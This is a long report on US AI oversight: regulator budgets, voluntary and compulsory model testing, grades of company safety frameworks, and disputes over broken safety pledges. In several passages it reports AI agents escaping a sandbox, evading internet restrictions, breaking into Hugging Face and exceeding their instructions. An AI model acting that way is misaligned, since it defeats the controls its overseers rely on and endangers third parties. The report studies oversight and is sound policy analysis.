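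In exchange, the draft would let federal law override state AI laws for three years, as Kelley (2026) reported in *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years*. According to Transformer, this provision was so broad that most Democrats could not accept it, which all but ended the draft's chances in the current Congress. The balance has changed since the midterms. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) relays a Politico report that Lori Trahan, the draft's Democratic co-author, is reworking the FRONTIER Act so that it would override only weaker state laws. It would also require audits and disclosure for AI systems that help to build new models. Obernolte has not agreed to the changes, and any bill would still need the president's signature or enough votes to override his veto.

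### Why a budget ratio does not measure adequacy

Critics of American oversight often set CAISI's budget beside what the companies spend. Anthropic's computing bill was running at about $17.9 billion a year in early 2026, so CAISI's $10 million is

$10 million ÷ $17.9 billion ≈ 0.06 per cent

of it. The $28 million request would raise this to 0.16 per cent, and $100 million to 0.56 per cent.

The ratio compares spending on different things. Much of Anthropic's computing power serves customers, and a government does not have to match that to test a model. If Anthropic's computing bill doubled next year, CAISI's share would halve, even if CAISI tested the same models just as well. The ratio also leaves out legal powers. An inspector who can require a company to run a test on its own chips needs far less money than one who has to rent chips.

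A better way to judge a government body's budget is to estimate what its work would cost. Suppose the body has to examine 12 frontier models a year, and each examination takes ten specialists two months and uses $500,000 of computing. If each specialist costs $350,000 a year, that comes to about $1.1 million per model, or $13 million a year. Placing four inspectors in each of five companies, at the same cost per person, would add $7 million. The body would need about $20 million a year whether the companies spent $10 billion or $100 billion on chips. If it also had to repeat parts of the companies' training to check their claims, its costs would rise with the size of the models, and $20 million would be far too little.

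On these invented figures, CAISI's $10 million would not cover even the examinations, and the $20 million in Obernolte's committee bill would cover both tasks but no research. Different tasks would require a different amount, but the published proposals do not derive their amounts from any stated task. Obernolte said he believed $100 million would be needed "when the dust settles".

OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia spent about $7.5 million on federal lobbying in the third quarter of 2026, nearly 60 per cent more than a year earlier, according to *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* by the Project On Government Oversight (POGO), a watchdog group. POGO puts their total since the start of 2024 at about $37 million, roughly half of it in 2026. The three companies therefore spent more on lobbying in the first nine months of 2026 than Congress gave CAISI for the whole year. At the third-quarter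 rate, they would spend $30 million in a year, slightly more than the administration has requested for CAISI.

The lobbying total is reasonable evidence that the companies care about what Congress does, but weak evidence about what they want. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the nonprofit Alliance for Secure AI Action, told POGO that "all of the money is on the side of no regulation", but the total cannot support that claim. Anthropic has lobbied for stricter rules, and Nvidia has a large commercial interest in permission to sell chips to China, which has little to do with who inspects models. The total also leaves out campaign donations and public relations.

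### Regulators in other industries

Nuclear, aviation and medicines regulators have more staff than any AI body, but the more important difference is that companies need their permission. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has about 2,800 employees and a budget of more than $900 million, most of which the law requires it to recover in fees from the companies it regulates. The US has 94 operating reactors, so the budget is about $10 million per reactor, as much as Congress gave CAISI to cover all frontier models in the country. The per-reactor figure is somewhat too high, since the NRC also oversees nuclear fuel, waste and medical materials.

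The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) keeps inspectors permanently at every nuclear power plant, and they don't need the owner's invitation. In 1987 it ordered the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania to shut down after learning that control-room operators had been sleeping on duty, although nobody had been harmed. The NRC had both the information and the authority to act before an accident happened.

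Medicines regulators can intervene earlier in development. A US drug company must submit its plans to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) and wait 30 days before it first tests a drug on people, and the FDA can halt a trial at any point. An AI regulator with equivalent powers would have authority over training and internal use as well as release. In fiscal 2025, a company paid about $4.3 million in fees to apply to sell a new drug if the application relied on clinical data. Fees like this let a regulator grow with its industry without waiting for Congress. Charging the same amount for 12 frontier models a year would raise about $52 million, five times CAISI's appropriation.

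Fees can also encourage regulatory capture. The FDA's fee agreements set deadlines for its reviews, and critics have long argued that the deadlines push the agency to decide too fast. The Great American AI Act draft would reduce this danger by combining fees with public money.

A regulator with the power to stop a dangerous product may not use it in time if it relies on the manufacturer for the knowledge it needs. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) must certify an aircraft design before an airline can fly it, and can ground a whole fleet. It approved the Boeing 737 Max after delegating much of the work to Boeing's own employees. It grounded the aircraft for 20 months from March 2019, but only after two crashes had killed 346 people. Even a well-funded AI regulator could make the same mistake if it took its test results from the companies.

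### What voluntary access can and cannot secure

People who doubt the need for compulsory powers can point to UK AISI as evidence that good tests and good connections can achieve a lot without a statute. Transformer notes that OpenAI's published documentation for GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's for Mythos and Fable both list several vulnerabilities that UK AISI found. When a company fixes such a flaw, its users benefit even if the tester could not have forced the repair. UK AISI also works with the National Cyber Security Centre, and its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, advises the prime minister on AI.

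The same documents don't credit CAISI with finding any vulnerabilities, possibly because its budget is smaller. CAISI may still have found some, since a government can share findings with a company on condition that they stay secret. CAISI has respected researchers too, including Paul Christiano, who once led alignment work on language models at OpenAI.

Companies may also tell a tester more when it cannot punish them. US pilots can report their own mistakes in confidence to a programme run by NASA, which has no power over their licences, and doing so often spares them a penalty. The Great American AI Act draft would similarly keep information that companies share with CAISI in its general work confidential, and would bar federal, state and local governments from using it to regulate the activity concerned. Aviation can offer this protection because the FAA also has its own inspectors and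 compulsory powers. If voluntary reports were the main source of information about AI models, the same protection could leave officials aware of a danger but unable to use what they knew.

When testing is voluntary, a company can refuse to take part, withdraw after a critical finding, or offer limited access shortly before a launch. Companies with more to hide have more reason to do so. Testers also cannot compare companies fairly if one gives them a model without its safeguards and another gives them only the public version. The company decides whether to delay the release, whatever the testers find.

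President Trump's executive order of 2 June keeps American testing voluntary. It asks agencies to design a scheme in which developers may give the government access to a model for up to 30 days before sharing it with other trusted partners, and it rules out mandatory licensing, according to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*. Even a company that cooperated fully might already have used a model internally for months before showing it to officials.

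Josh Gottheimer, a Democratic congressman, argues that private testers cannot fill the gap because they lack the capacity and the security clearances. The American AI Security Act, which he introduced on 10 November with the Republican Mike Lawler, would require developers to give the National Security Agency access to powerful models before release, along with information about their training and safety tests. The agency would have 30 days to review a model, extendable by another 30. Developers would generally have to follow its recommendations before releasing the model, but they could go ahead if the government missed the deadline. The agency's power to block a release would therefore depend on having enough staff and funding to finish its reviews on time.

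## What published safety frameworks promise and how they are graded

California requires the largest AI developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, but each company writes its own. If the wording is loose enough, no outsider could show that the company had broken it. Two nonprofits have graded these frameworks: SaferAI, which researches risk management for AI, and the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for limits on the most advanced AI. Neither gives any company a high mark.

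### How OpenAI's framework works

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers three kinds of capability: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. OpenAI tracks a capability only if the danger is plausible, measurable, severe, new, and either immediate or impossible to remedy. It defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

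Each capability has two thresholds, High and Critical. In cybersecurity, a model reaches High if it removes existing bottlenecks to large-scale attacks, for example by automating whole operations against reasonably well-defended targets. It reaches Critical if, with the right tools, it can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step. In August 2026, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* described preliminary evidence that an upcoming model, Astra, might reach Critical. By 1 September, OpenAI had run more tests and named Astra its first Critical model in *Path to Astra*.

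OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) requires safeguards before release for models that reach the High threshold, and during development as well for models that reach Critical. To guard against misuse, OpenAI aims to make its models resist attempts to trick them, to catch harmful use through monitoring, and to limit who gets access. It has committed to halt further development if a model reaches Critical before the company has specified good enough safeguards. But it describes the necessary security in detail only for High models.

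OpenAI staff write up a model's abilities in one report and the planned safeguards in another. The Safety Advisory Group, an internal committee, reviews both and makes a recommendation. The company's leadership then decides, and can overrule the group or act without it. A board committee can reverse the leadership's decision but does not have to review every case, and nobody outside the company has a vote.

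OpenAI is changing these rules. In August, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported that a new version was coming. OpenAI still used the Critical level on 5 November, when it gave that rating to a specialised model for security researchers, according to CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating*. Two weeks later, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) described a safety review that a model must pass before employees can use it for practical work, and another before release. OpenAI wrote that the advisory group "may" review these judgments, which leaves open whether the group sees all of them.

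### Vague and testable clauses

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2026), SaferAI's study of 12 companies, quotes some clauses that an outsider could test and others that nobody could test.

| Subject | Vague | Testable |
|---|---|---|
| AI that speeds up AI research | "substantially accelerating from historical rates" (Google DeepMind, version 3.0) | "substantially accelerating (e.g. 2x) from 2020–2024 rates" (Google DeepMind, version 2.0) |
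| Keeping assessments up to date | Safety cases "may be updated if deemed necessary" (Google DeepMind, version 3.0) | New tests every three months, or when performance rises sixfold (Naver) |
| Outside checks | Expert advice on safeguards "as deemed appropriate" (G42) | Yearly external audits of compliance (G42) |

If Google DeepMind's research were running at 2.3 times its 2020–2024 rate, an evaluator with the right data could conclude under version 2.0 that the company had crossed its threshold. Under version 3.0, the evaluator and the company could agree on the 2.3 figure and still disagree about whether the acceleration was substantial. Even the testable clause helps only someone who can see the data, usually an employee or an embedded evaluator.

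Companies are vaguest about how well their safeguards must work. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, an online commentary, argues that OpenAI's framework "isn't much of a commitment" because the company does not state how sure it must be that the safeguards work. In SaferAI's study, no company scored above 10 per cent for setting measurable standards for its safeguards against misuse. One such standard would be that fewer than 1 per cent of jailbreaks (prompts designed to bypass a model's safeguards) succeed, though a company that missed this target could still dispute which attacks should count.

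Some of the vagueness is reasonable, because nobody yet knows which precautions will work for future models, and a precise rule could turn out to be wrong. Stelling and colleagues accept that loose wording may suit a company that uses its framework to learn and experiment. Such wording is a serious fault if regulators and the public are supposed to use the framework to hold the company to its commitments.

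### SaferAI's study of 12 frameworks

Stelling and colleagues graded every company that had published a framework after signing a set of voluntary commitments at the 2024 AI summit in Seoul. They took their 65 criteria from risk management in industries such as aviation, nuclear power and finance, and sorted them into four dimensions that each count for a quarter of the total:

- **Risk identification** is about finding known and unknown dangers and working out how they could lead to harm.
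- **Risk analysis and evaluation** is about deciding how much risk is acceptable and turning that into thresholds.
- **Risk treatment** covers security, safeguards and monitoring.
- **Risk governance** covers who decides, who can challenge the decision and who audits the result.

A framework scores 0 per cent on a criterion it does not mention, 10 for a bare acknowledgement, 25 for partial coverage, 50 for moderate coverage, 75 for substantial detail, and 90 or 100 for excellent or exemplary treatment. Wording such as "we may consider" scores lower than "we will". One researcher did the initial scoring for three dimensions, another did it for governance, and two more checked all 780 scores. The team weighted the criteria within each dimension by how important it judged them to be, and published its reasons for every score.

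| Company | Identification | Analysis and evaluation | Treatment | Governance | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 26% | 21% | 41% | 49% | 34% |
| OpenAI | 32% | 28% | 38% | 35% | 33% |
| G42 | 17% | 18% | 24% | 38% | 24% |
| Meta | 23% | 27% | 20% | 15% | 21% |
| Google DeepMind | 22% | 21% | 27% | 12% | 20% |
| Microsoft | 7% | 13% | 28% | 25% | 18% |
| Amazon | 11% | 16% | 23% | 21% | 18% |
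| xAI | 22% | 21% | 5% | 16% | 16% |
| Nvidia | 14% | 11% | 14% | 23% | 16% |
| Magic | 12% | 14% | 8% | 10% | 11% |
| Naver | 7% | 7% | 8% | 18% | 10% |
| Cohere | 7% | 5% | 12% | 7% | 8% |
| Median | 16% | 17% | 21% | 20% | 18% |
| Best clause from any company | 47% | 39% | 54% | 75% | 54% |

The medians of the four dimensions are close together, so the last row is more informative. It shows what a company would score if it copied the best clause any of the 12 had written on each criterion. Such a company would score 75 per cent for governance but only 39 per cent for risk analysis and evaluation. Stelling and colleagues suggest that banks and nuclear plants worked out long ago how to run audits and risk committees, so AI companies could adopt those practices. Good methods for measuring AI risk may not exist yet.

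Companies explain how they will make decisions much better than they explain what risks they would refuse to accept. Ten of the 12 scored at least 50 per cent for how they decide whether to go ahead with a model, but all scored below 25 per cent for defining how much risk they would tolerate. The median score for measures against loss of control was 6 per cent. No company scored above 10 per cent for looking for kinds of danger it had not already listed, although OpenAI had promised a team for this in an earlier version of its framework. None promised to let outside evaluators report their findings without interference.

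The paper calls its standard aspirational and cautions that a young field may naturally score low on criteria from industries with decades of practice. Anthropic's score of 34 per cent therefore doesn't mean that it manages risk a third as well as a nuclear plant. A fairer target is the 54 per cent that a company could reach by copying clauses its peers have already written. Even that may be too high, because the best score on 16 of the 65 criteria came from a company other than the five leading developers. A company far from the frontier can promise a lot if it doesn't expect to have to act on it.

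The ranking is also less firm than the table suggests. If governance were left out of the average, OpenAI would lead with about 33 per cent to Anthropic's 29, and G42 would drop from third to fifth. The authors disclose that SaferAI had helped to write G42's framework. They graded version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy, which the company replaced in February 2026.

### The Future of Life Institute's index

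For the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), seven outside experts graded nine companies in six domains. The institute collected evidence on 37 indicators up to 3 June 2026 from company documents, news reports, test results and a 35-question survey, which five of the companies answered. Each expert gave letter grades in the domains they knew best and decided how much each indicator should count. The institute converted the grades to points, with 0 for an F, 4 for an A and 4.3 for an A+, then averaged them within each domain and averaged the six domain scores.

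| Company | Score | Overall | Risk assessment | Current harms | Safety frameworks | Existential safety | Governance | Information sharing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 | C+ | C+ | B- | B- | D+ | B | B+ |
| OpenAI | 2.28 | C | C+ | C | C+ | D+ | C | B- |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 | C | C+ | C | C | D | C- | B- |
| Meta | 1.32 | D+ | D+ | D- | C- | F | D+ | D+ |
| Z.ai | 0.88 | D- | F | C- | D- | F | F | D |
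| Alibaba Cloud | 0.87 | D- | F | C- | D- | F | D- | D |
| xAI | 0.65 | F | D- | F | D | F | F | D |
| DeepSeek | 0.47 | F | F | D- | F | F | F | D- |
| Mistral | 0.33 | F | F | F | F | F | F | D- |

Six of the nine companies failed in existential safety, which covers preparation for AI that matches or exceeds human abilities, and none did better than a D+. The institute's text lists the best grade in this category as a C- and OpenAI's overall grade as a C+, but both differ from the grades in its table. The experts found that even the three leading companies had "no explicit safety strategy", but gave them some credit for publishing research and supporting outside researchers. One expert objected to relying on interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model, because "detection is not prevention".

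*AI Company Safety Practices Fall Short of Public Commitments* (Cumming, 2025) reports that Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist and one of the graders, wants proof that companies can cut the yearly risk of losing control of AI to one in a hundred million, as for nuclear reactors. A company could improve a great deal and still fall far short of that standard.

The overall grade hides much of this failure because existential safety counts no more than information sharing. If existential safety made up half of the total, Anthropic's score would fall to between 2.1 and 2.3, a C. For a reader who worries mainly about losing control of AI, the D+ for existential safety is more relevant than the overall grade.

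### How the index has changed

The index has appeared four times since late 2024. Anthropic has come first in every edition.

| Edition | Companies | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Late 2024 | 6 | C | D+ | D+ |
| July 2025 | 7 | C+ | C | C- |
| December 2025 | 8 | C+ | C+ | C |
| July 2026 | 9 | C+ | C | C |

Small changes in these grades mean little. OpenAI fell from C+ to C in 2026, but its score may have dropped by as little as 0.02 points, since it scored 2.28 and a C+ starts at 2.3. Grades for existential safety have hardly changed. No company scored above D in that domain in the July 2025 edition of the Future of Life Institute's index, hosted on a Chinese document site as *AI安全指数*.

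The 2026 edition kept all 35 indicators from December 2025 and added two, on how companies respond to serious incidents and on military use of their AI. Both count towards the current harms grades, so those grades are not strictly comparable with earlier ones. For the first time, the survey also covered companies' financial and other ties to their outside evaluators. Mistral was added to the index, and Robert Trager of Oxford joined the panel, which was otherwise similar.

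xAI's fall from fourth place to seventh has several possible causes. The experts criticised it over sexual images that its Grok model had produced, including of minors, and over large gaps in its tests for dangerous capabilities. It also failed to answer the survey, which lowered its grade for information sharing and left the experts with less evidence. They did not publish the weights they used, so nobody outside the panel can tell how much each of these mattered.

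### What the grades measure

Grades like these reward disclosure. When the Future of Life Institute explained OpenAI's second place in July 2025, it mentioned that the company had shared more about its outside tests, published a detailed account of how its models should behave, and filled in the survey. If Corvane tested every model thoroughly and published nothing, a competitor that did half as much testing and published all of it would get the better grade. The institute admits that it often cannot tell poor transparency from poor safety practice, and that it has to assume official reports are true. eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* points out that the grades are averaged opinions rather than audit results.

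Stelling and colleagues reply that companies ought to document the practices being graded. If a framework scores low, the company either manages risk badly or has kept outsiders from knowing that it manages risk well. This is a strong argument about oversight, because outsiders cannot judge practices they cannot see, but a weak one about how safe the company is.

The grades also depend on who gives them. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) notes that the institute has long pushed for aggressive action on catastrophic risk, and that several panel members share its concerns. Panel member David Krueger founded the organisation Evitable, and another member, Sneha Revanur, runs a group that lobbies for AI regulation. The institute replies that it chose the panel members for their expertise and lack of conflicts of interest, and that it leaves the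 grading to them. But a panel that agreed with Huang would probably have graded differently.

The institute keeps individual grades confidential, so readers cannot see how much the experts disagreed. If one of five experts grading a domain gave a company a B instead of a D, the company's overall score would rise by about 0.07 points. That would not change the order of the top three, but it is far more than the 0.01 points separating Z.ai from Alibaba Cloud. SaferAI's scores also depend on judgement, but readers can check the reasons for each one.

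The institute's campaigning affects two of the indicators more directly. Companies get credit for answering the institute's survey and for endorsing its own October 2025 statement, which calls for a ban on superintelligence until scientists broadly agree it can be developed safely. If the experts weighted all ten information-sharing indicators equally, moving from an F to an A on both would raise a company's overall score by 0.13 points. This is about half the gap between OpenAI and Google DeepMind, so the choice of panel probably matters more.

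Mistral, which came last, told Axios that the index penalises companies that release open-weight models, because their customers decide which safety controls to build in. This may be a fair complaint about some of the safeguard indicators, but it does not explain why Mistral has not published a safety framework, since only the developer can test a model before anyone else has it.

Neither organisation has shown that companies with better grades have fewer incidents. The institute's latest index, published in early July 2026, ranked OpenAI first on risk assessment. Days later, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. One case doesn't prove that the grades are useless, and the institute's written comments were more accurate than its grade. The institute had noted that outsiders finished testing OpenAI's models only after the company had used them widely internally, and had advised OpenAI to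 assess the risks of internal use before it began.

A proper test would compare each edition's grades with incidents in the following months. It would have to leave out the current harms domain, which already includes past incidents, and allow for how capable and widely used each company's models are, because even a careless company may have few incidents if hardly anyone uses its models. With only nine companies, the correlation between grades and incidents would have to reach about 0.7, where 1 is a perfect match, to be unlikely to arise by chance.

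Max Tegmark, who chairs the institute, defended the index to Axios, saying that its survey is "already having an impact in internal discussions" and that companies' growing willingness to answer shows they care. If he is right, the index may do some good even if it predicts nothing. But companies can raise their grades by publishing more without changing how they work.

### Agreement between the two gradings

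Both organisations graded the frameworks of five companies, which SaferAI's scores put in the order Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta, Google DeepMind, xAI. The institute's experts gave the same order, except that they put Google DeepMind ahead of Meta, so the rank correlation is 0.9. Two unrelated orders would match at least this well only about 4 per cent of the time.

The agreement is weaker evidence because the gradings were not independent. For its safety frameworks domain, the institute used SaferAI's indicators and some of SaferAI's evidence, although the institute's experts did their own scoring. The agreement is still some evidence that the frameworks differ in quality and that their order does not depend on one team's reading. The disagreement over Meta is easy to explain if the experts considered more than the documents. Stelling and colleagues found that Meta's framework was more explicit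 about how dangers could unfold, while Google DeepMind's relied more on phrases such as "if deemed necessary". Other rankings put Google DeepMind higher partly because they also count its research and published test results.

Both organisations mostly read what companies publish about themselves, and they can agree about those documents without knowing whether the companies do what the documents describe. Their agreement therefore does not show that the higher-ranked companies behave more safely.

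They also disagree about how good the best frameworks are. Anthropic's got a B- from the institute's experts and 34 per cent from SaferAI. The experts graded a newer version, but they thought it had been weakened, so the difference in versions does not explain the gap. Their scale uses a different standard. The institute writes that even the strongest companies remain far from adequate, but it doesn't state which grade would be enough.

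## Whether companies keep their commitments and who can check

The grades for safety frameworks measure what companies promise. A company may still break a promise, rewrite it before having to act on it, or make one that nobody outside the company can check.

OpenAI may not have kept its 2023 pledge of computing power to its superalignment team. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI gives US government early access to new frontier AI models*, Jan Leike, who had helped lead the team, said OpenAI had broken the pledge. Altman then reaffirmed it in August 2024, but as at least 20 per cent of OpenAI's computing resources for "safety measures". That category is much broader than the team's research, and OpenAI could include work it would have done anyway. OpenAI has published no records showing whether it met either version of the pledge.

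### The 2023 White House commitments

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) is the most systematic study of whether AI companies keep their promises, but its evidence ends in December 2024. It scored 16 companies on eight commitments they had made to the Biden administration. Fifteen of the companies signed in 2023, and Apple joined in July 2024. Among other things, they promised to test their models for dangers, share information about risks, protect model weights and reward outsiders who report flaws.

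The researchers divided the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators. The promise to protect model weights, for example, became three indicators, covering cybersecurity for the weights, a programme to detect insider threats, and limits on which staff have access. A company earned a point if its own public documents showed it had done what the indicator described. Two researchers independently scored every company on every indicator, and the whole team settled their disagreements.

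The companies scored 53 per cent on average. OpenAI earned 25 of the 30 points, Anthropic 24, Google 23 and Microsoft 22, while Apple earned 4. Companies did worst on protecting model weights, where the average was 17 per cent and 11 companies scored zero. Only OpenAI and Anthropic could show that they shared non-public information with the government.

A zero means that the researchers found no public proof that a company kept its commitment, not that the company broke it. A company may have good reason not to disclose how it protects its model weights. The method can also be too generous. Companies often got full marks on the four indicators for labelling AI-generated images and audio, worth 13 percentage points, because they made neither. Wang and colleagues also gave credit for a helpful step even when the company's other actions undermined it.

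Each of the top four companies is one point ahead of the next, so their order is uncertain. The two scorers initially agreed on 76 per cent of their 480 decisions, but they would have agreed on about half by chance if each had awarded points at about the final average rate.

The scores also cannot show whether the commitments changed anything, since a company might have tested its models even without promising the White House it would. Wang and colleagues suggest that companies publish a report six months after making a commitment, explaining what they have done to meet it. Such a report would be most useful if it also described what the company was doing before it made the commitment.

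### Disputes over broken promises

Companies accused of breaking a promise often reply that the promise did not cover what they did. At the 2024 Seoul summit, Google promised to be open about how it tests its frontier models. In March 2025, it let the public use Gemini 2.5 Pro weeks before it published a safety document for the model. In August 2025, *TIME* reported that 60 British lawmakers had accused Google of breaking its promise. Google had labelled the first version experimental, so the dispute was partly about whether an experimental version counts as a release.

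A similar dispute arose in February 2026 under California's new law, which requires large developers to follow their own frameworks. *Fortune* reported that the Midas Project, a watchdog group, had accused OpenAI of breaking the law with its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI had treated the model as High in cybersecurity, and the group argued that OpenAI's framework therefore required safeguards against misbehaviour by the model itself. OpenAI replied that it meant the rule only for models that can also work alone for long periods, but acknowledged that the wording was ambiguous.

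The most serious dispute reached court on 16 November, when California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face break-in. His office alleges that OpenAI assured the public that it ran experimental tests under strict controls and constant oversight, while ignoring or missing signs that its agents had escaped, according to The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks* (2026). Scripps News' *California AG calls OpenAI a ‘public nuisance’ in new lawsuit* reports that Bonta wants a judge to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up any profits from the risky practices. No court has ruled on the allegations, and OpenAI says the suit singles it out for a problem that every major AI lab has identified.

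Bonta relies on public nuisance law and a state ban on unfair or fraudulent business practices, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI* (2026). If he wins, a company's general assurances about safety could have legal force even where its framework is too vague to enforce.

To win on deception, he has to show that the assurances were misleading. His complaint says OpenAI has made this hard by answering his office's September subpoena mainly with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages. The company says it has engaged constructively. An outsider without subpoena power would presumably get less. The court can order OpenAI to hand over documents and make its staff answer questions under oath, so the case may produce better evidence than any index, though perhaps not for years.

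OpenAI has also made promises to governments, and it cannot change these alone. The attorneys general of California and Delaware obtained 20 concessions when OpenAI restructured. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign group, thinks the most important is the requirement that directors consider only OpenAI's mission when making decisions about safety and security. This requirement is much firmer than a framework, but it is still hard to check because an outsider would have to find out what the directors considered.

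### How companies rewrote their pledges to pause

Companies can rewrite a commitment before it is tested. Anthropic, for example, had promised to define its fourth level of safeguards by the time a model reached the third. It dropped that promise in October 2024, when it changed how the levels worked, seven months before the release of Claude Opus 4 would have tested it. Obsolete found that the removal was missing from the main history of the policy on Anthropic's website, though it appeared in a linked document marking the changes.

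In February 2026 Anthropic made a much larger change. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reports that version 3.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy dropped a commitment to pause development if the company lacked adequate safeguards, and that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The new version relies instead on published safety roadmaps and risk reports.

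Other companies have made similar changes. OpenAI's 2025 framework allows it to relax its requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must announce the change and judge that it will not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. Google DeepMind wrote in version 2.0 of its framework that its decision to adopt the measures may depend on whether other developers adopt similar ones. The Future of Life Institute's reviewers concluded in July that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped commitments to pause near danger thresholds. Axios reports that the reviewers called this "moving the goalposts".

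The companies' reason is that a developer that pauses alone hands the lead to less careful rivals. The strength of that reason depends on how the rivals respond. Suppose a careful company and a careless one share the lead, and the chance of a disaster is 6 per cent if neither pauses. The chance rises to 10 per cent if the careful company pauses alone, and falls to 1 per cent if its pause persuades the other to pause too. Pausing is then safer only if the careless company is more than about 44 per cent likely to follow.

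The evidence is mixed on whether AI companies match each other's safety measures. When Anthropic committed to embedded evaluators in September, OpenAI's Sam Altman promised the same day to match it. But Google kept releasing new Gemini models this autumn while OpenAI and Anthropic held some of theirs back. Companies may copy only the measures that require little sacrifice.

If every company pledges to pause only when it is well ahead, no company has to pause in a close race, when the pressure to cut corners is greatest. The leading US companies are usually only a few months apart, and if that is not a significant lead, the condition will hardly ever be met.

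Companies need to revise their frameworks, since a rule from 2023 may be useless or harmful for a model built in 2026. But they could make it harder for themselves to drop a commitment just before it would apply. For example, a company could apply any weaker rule only to models it starts training at least six months after announcing the change.

### What explains the recent restraint

OpenAI and Anthropic have both delayed work this year despite weaker pledges. If a company delays work because of its framework, outsiders should be able to predict the delay from the framework's text. The company would stop when a model reaches a published threshold and resume when it meets published conditions.

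In an early case from May 2025, Anthropic applied its third-level safeguards to Claude Opus 4 although it had not determined whether the model had crossed the relevant threshold, according to CNBC's *Anthropic adds Claude 4 security measures*. Anthropic had identified both the danger and the response in its framework beforehand, and no incident had forced it to act. The restraint also required fairly little sacrifice, because Anthropic released the model the same day.

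OpenAI's handling of GPT-6 Astra fits only partly. Reuters reported that in August, when a Critical rating for cybersecurity was possible, the company paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter controls. On 3 September, two days after confirming the rating, it began releasing a version that refuses advanced requests about cyberattacks. The framework explains why OpenAI acted at that threshold and why it needed safeguards before release. But it gave outsiders no detailed security standard for a Critical model that they could use to judge whether Astra was ready. The Hugging Face break-in had also happened only weeks earlier, and OpenAI might have been less cautious without it.

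Incidents better explain OpenAI's training pauses. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) links the August pause to an unreleased model that had escaped its sandbox, an isolated environment for testing. For two weeks, OpenAI stopped using reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for success at tasks, to train models for release. It also delayed its largest planned run until 28 August. According to the Press Trust of India, it paused again in September after an agent in training got around its internet restrictions. Both times OpenAI acted after its controls had failed, although a framework should make a company act before that happens.

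The shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra in late September is harder to classify. OpenAI halted the release after its researchers raised safety concerns, and said it had to balance the model's capability against unauthorised behaviour, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*. Its framework sets thresholds for dangerous capabilities but none for disobedience, which could still matter because OpenAI must show that its safeguards against a misaligned model are good enough. Commercial judgement would also have favoured a halt, since few businesses want an agent that exceeds its instructions, and OpenAI was already under investigation. The internal test results are probably the best explanation, and both the framework and the market gave OpenAI reasons to take them seriously.

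Anthropic says no incident prompted its six-week training delay, Mathur reports. As far as anyone knows, that is true of Anthropic's own systems, but in September Amodei had urged every frontier company to act as if the Hugging Face break-in had happened to it. Anthropic's framework does not explain the delay well, because the February version no longer requires a pause when rivals are close. According to IANS's *Anthropic delays next AI model for safety work*, Amodei says Anthropic will extend the delay if its progress on safety and security is not satisfactory by January, and that it postponed releasing some models because they fell short of its standards. Unless Anthropic publishes what would count as satisfactory, outsiders cannot predict when training will start or tell whether it started too soon.

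The commercial explanation has some merit, but money probably made the delay easier without being the reason for it. Amodei announced the six-week delay on 30 November, eleven days after Anthropic raised $81 billion in its stock market debut, and that money made the delay easier to afford. But Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* reports that Amodei called the delays in launching models costly, and a company interested only in revenue would have kept to its schedule.

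The restraint also has limits. Anthropic had released two updated models on 9 November, and it is continuing with smaller research projects. It will also experiment with waiting 14 days before using more capable new models to help build their successors, which is at most about a quarter of the 60 to 90 days Amodei wants the law to require. Mowshowitz judges that Anthropic sometimes does the right thing when this hurts the company and sometimes does not, and that at other times circumstances force its decisions in ways that are not obvious.

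### What embedded evaluators can check

A company's own documents, however long, cannot settle whether it keeps its commitments. When DeepSeek released its v3.2 model in December 2025, the documentation mentioned no pre-release safety tests. Transformer's *The problem with DeepSeek* points out that the company may have run tests without disclosing them. Anthropic publishes hundreds of pages on its models and their risks, but *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models* (Ball, 2026) quotes Amodei as conceding that "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit".

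In Amodei's September proposal, the first task of embedded evaluators is to verify that a company follows its safety practices and commitments. They would also report incidents, examine how the company trains its models and see its internal risk assessments, according to NDTV Profit's *A 90-Day Wait Before AI Can Build Better AI?*.

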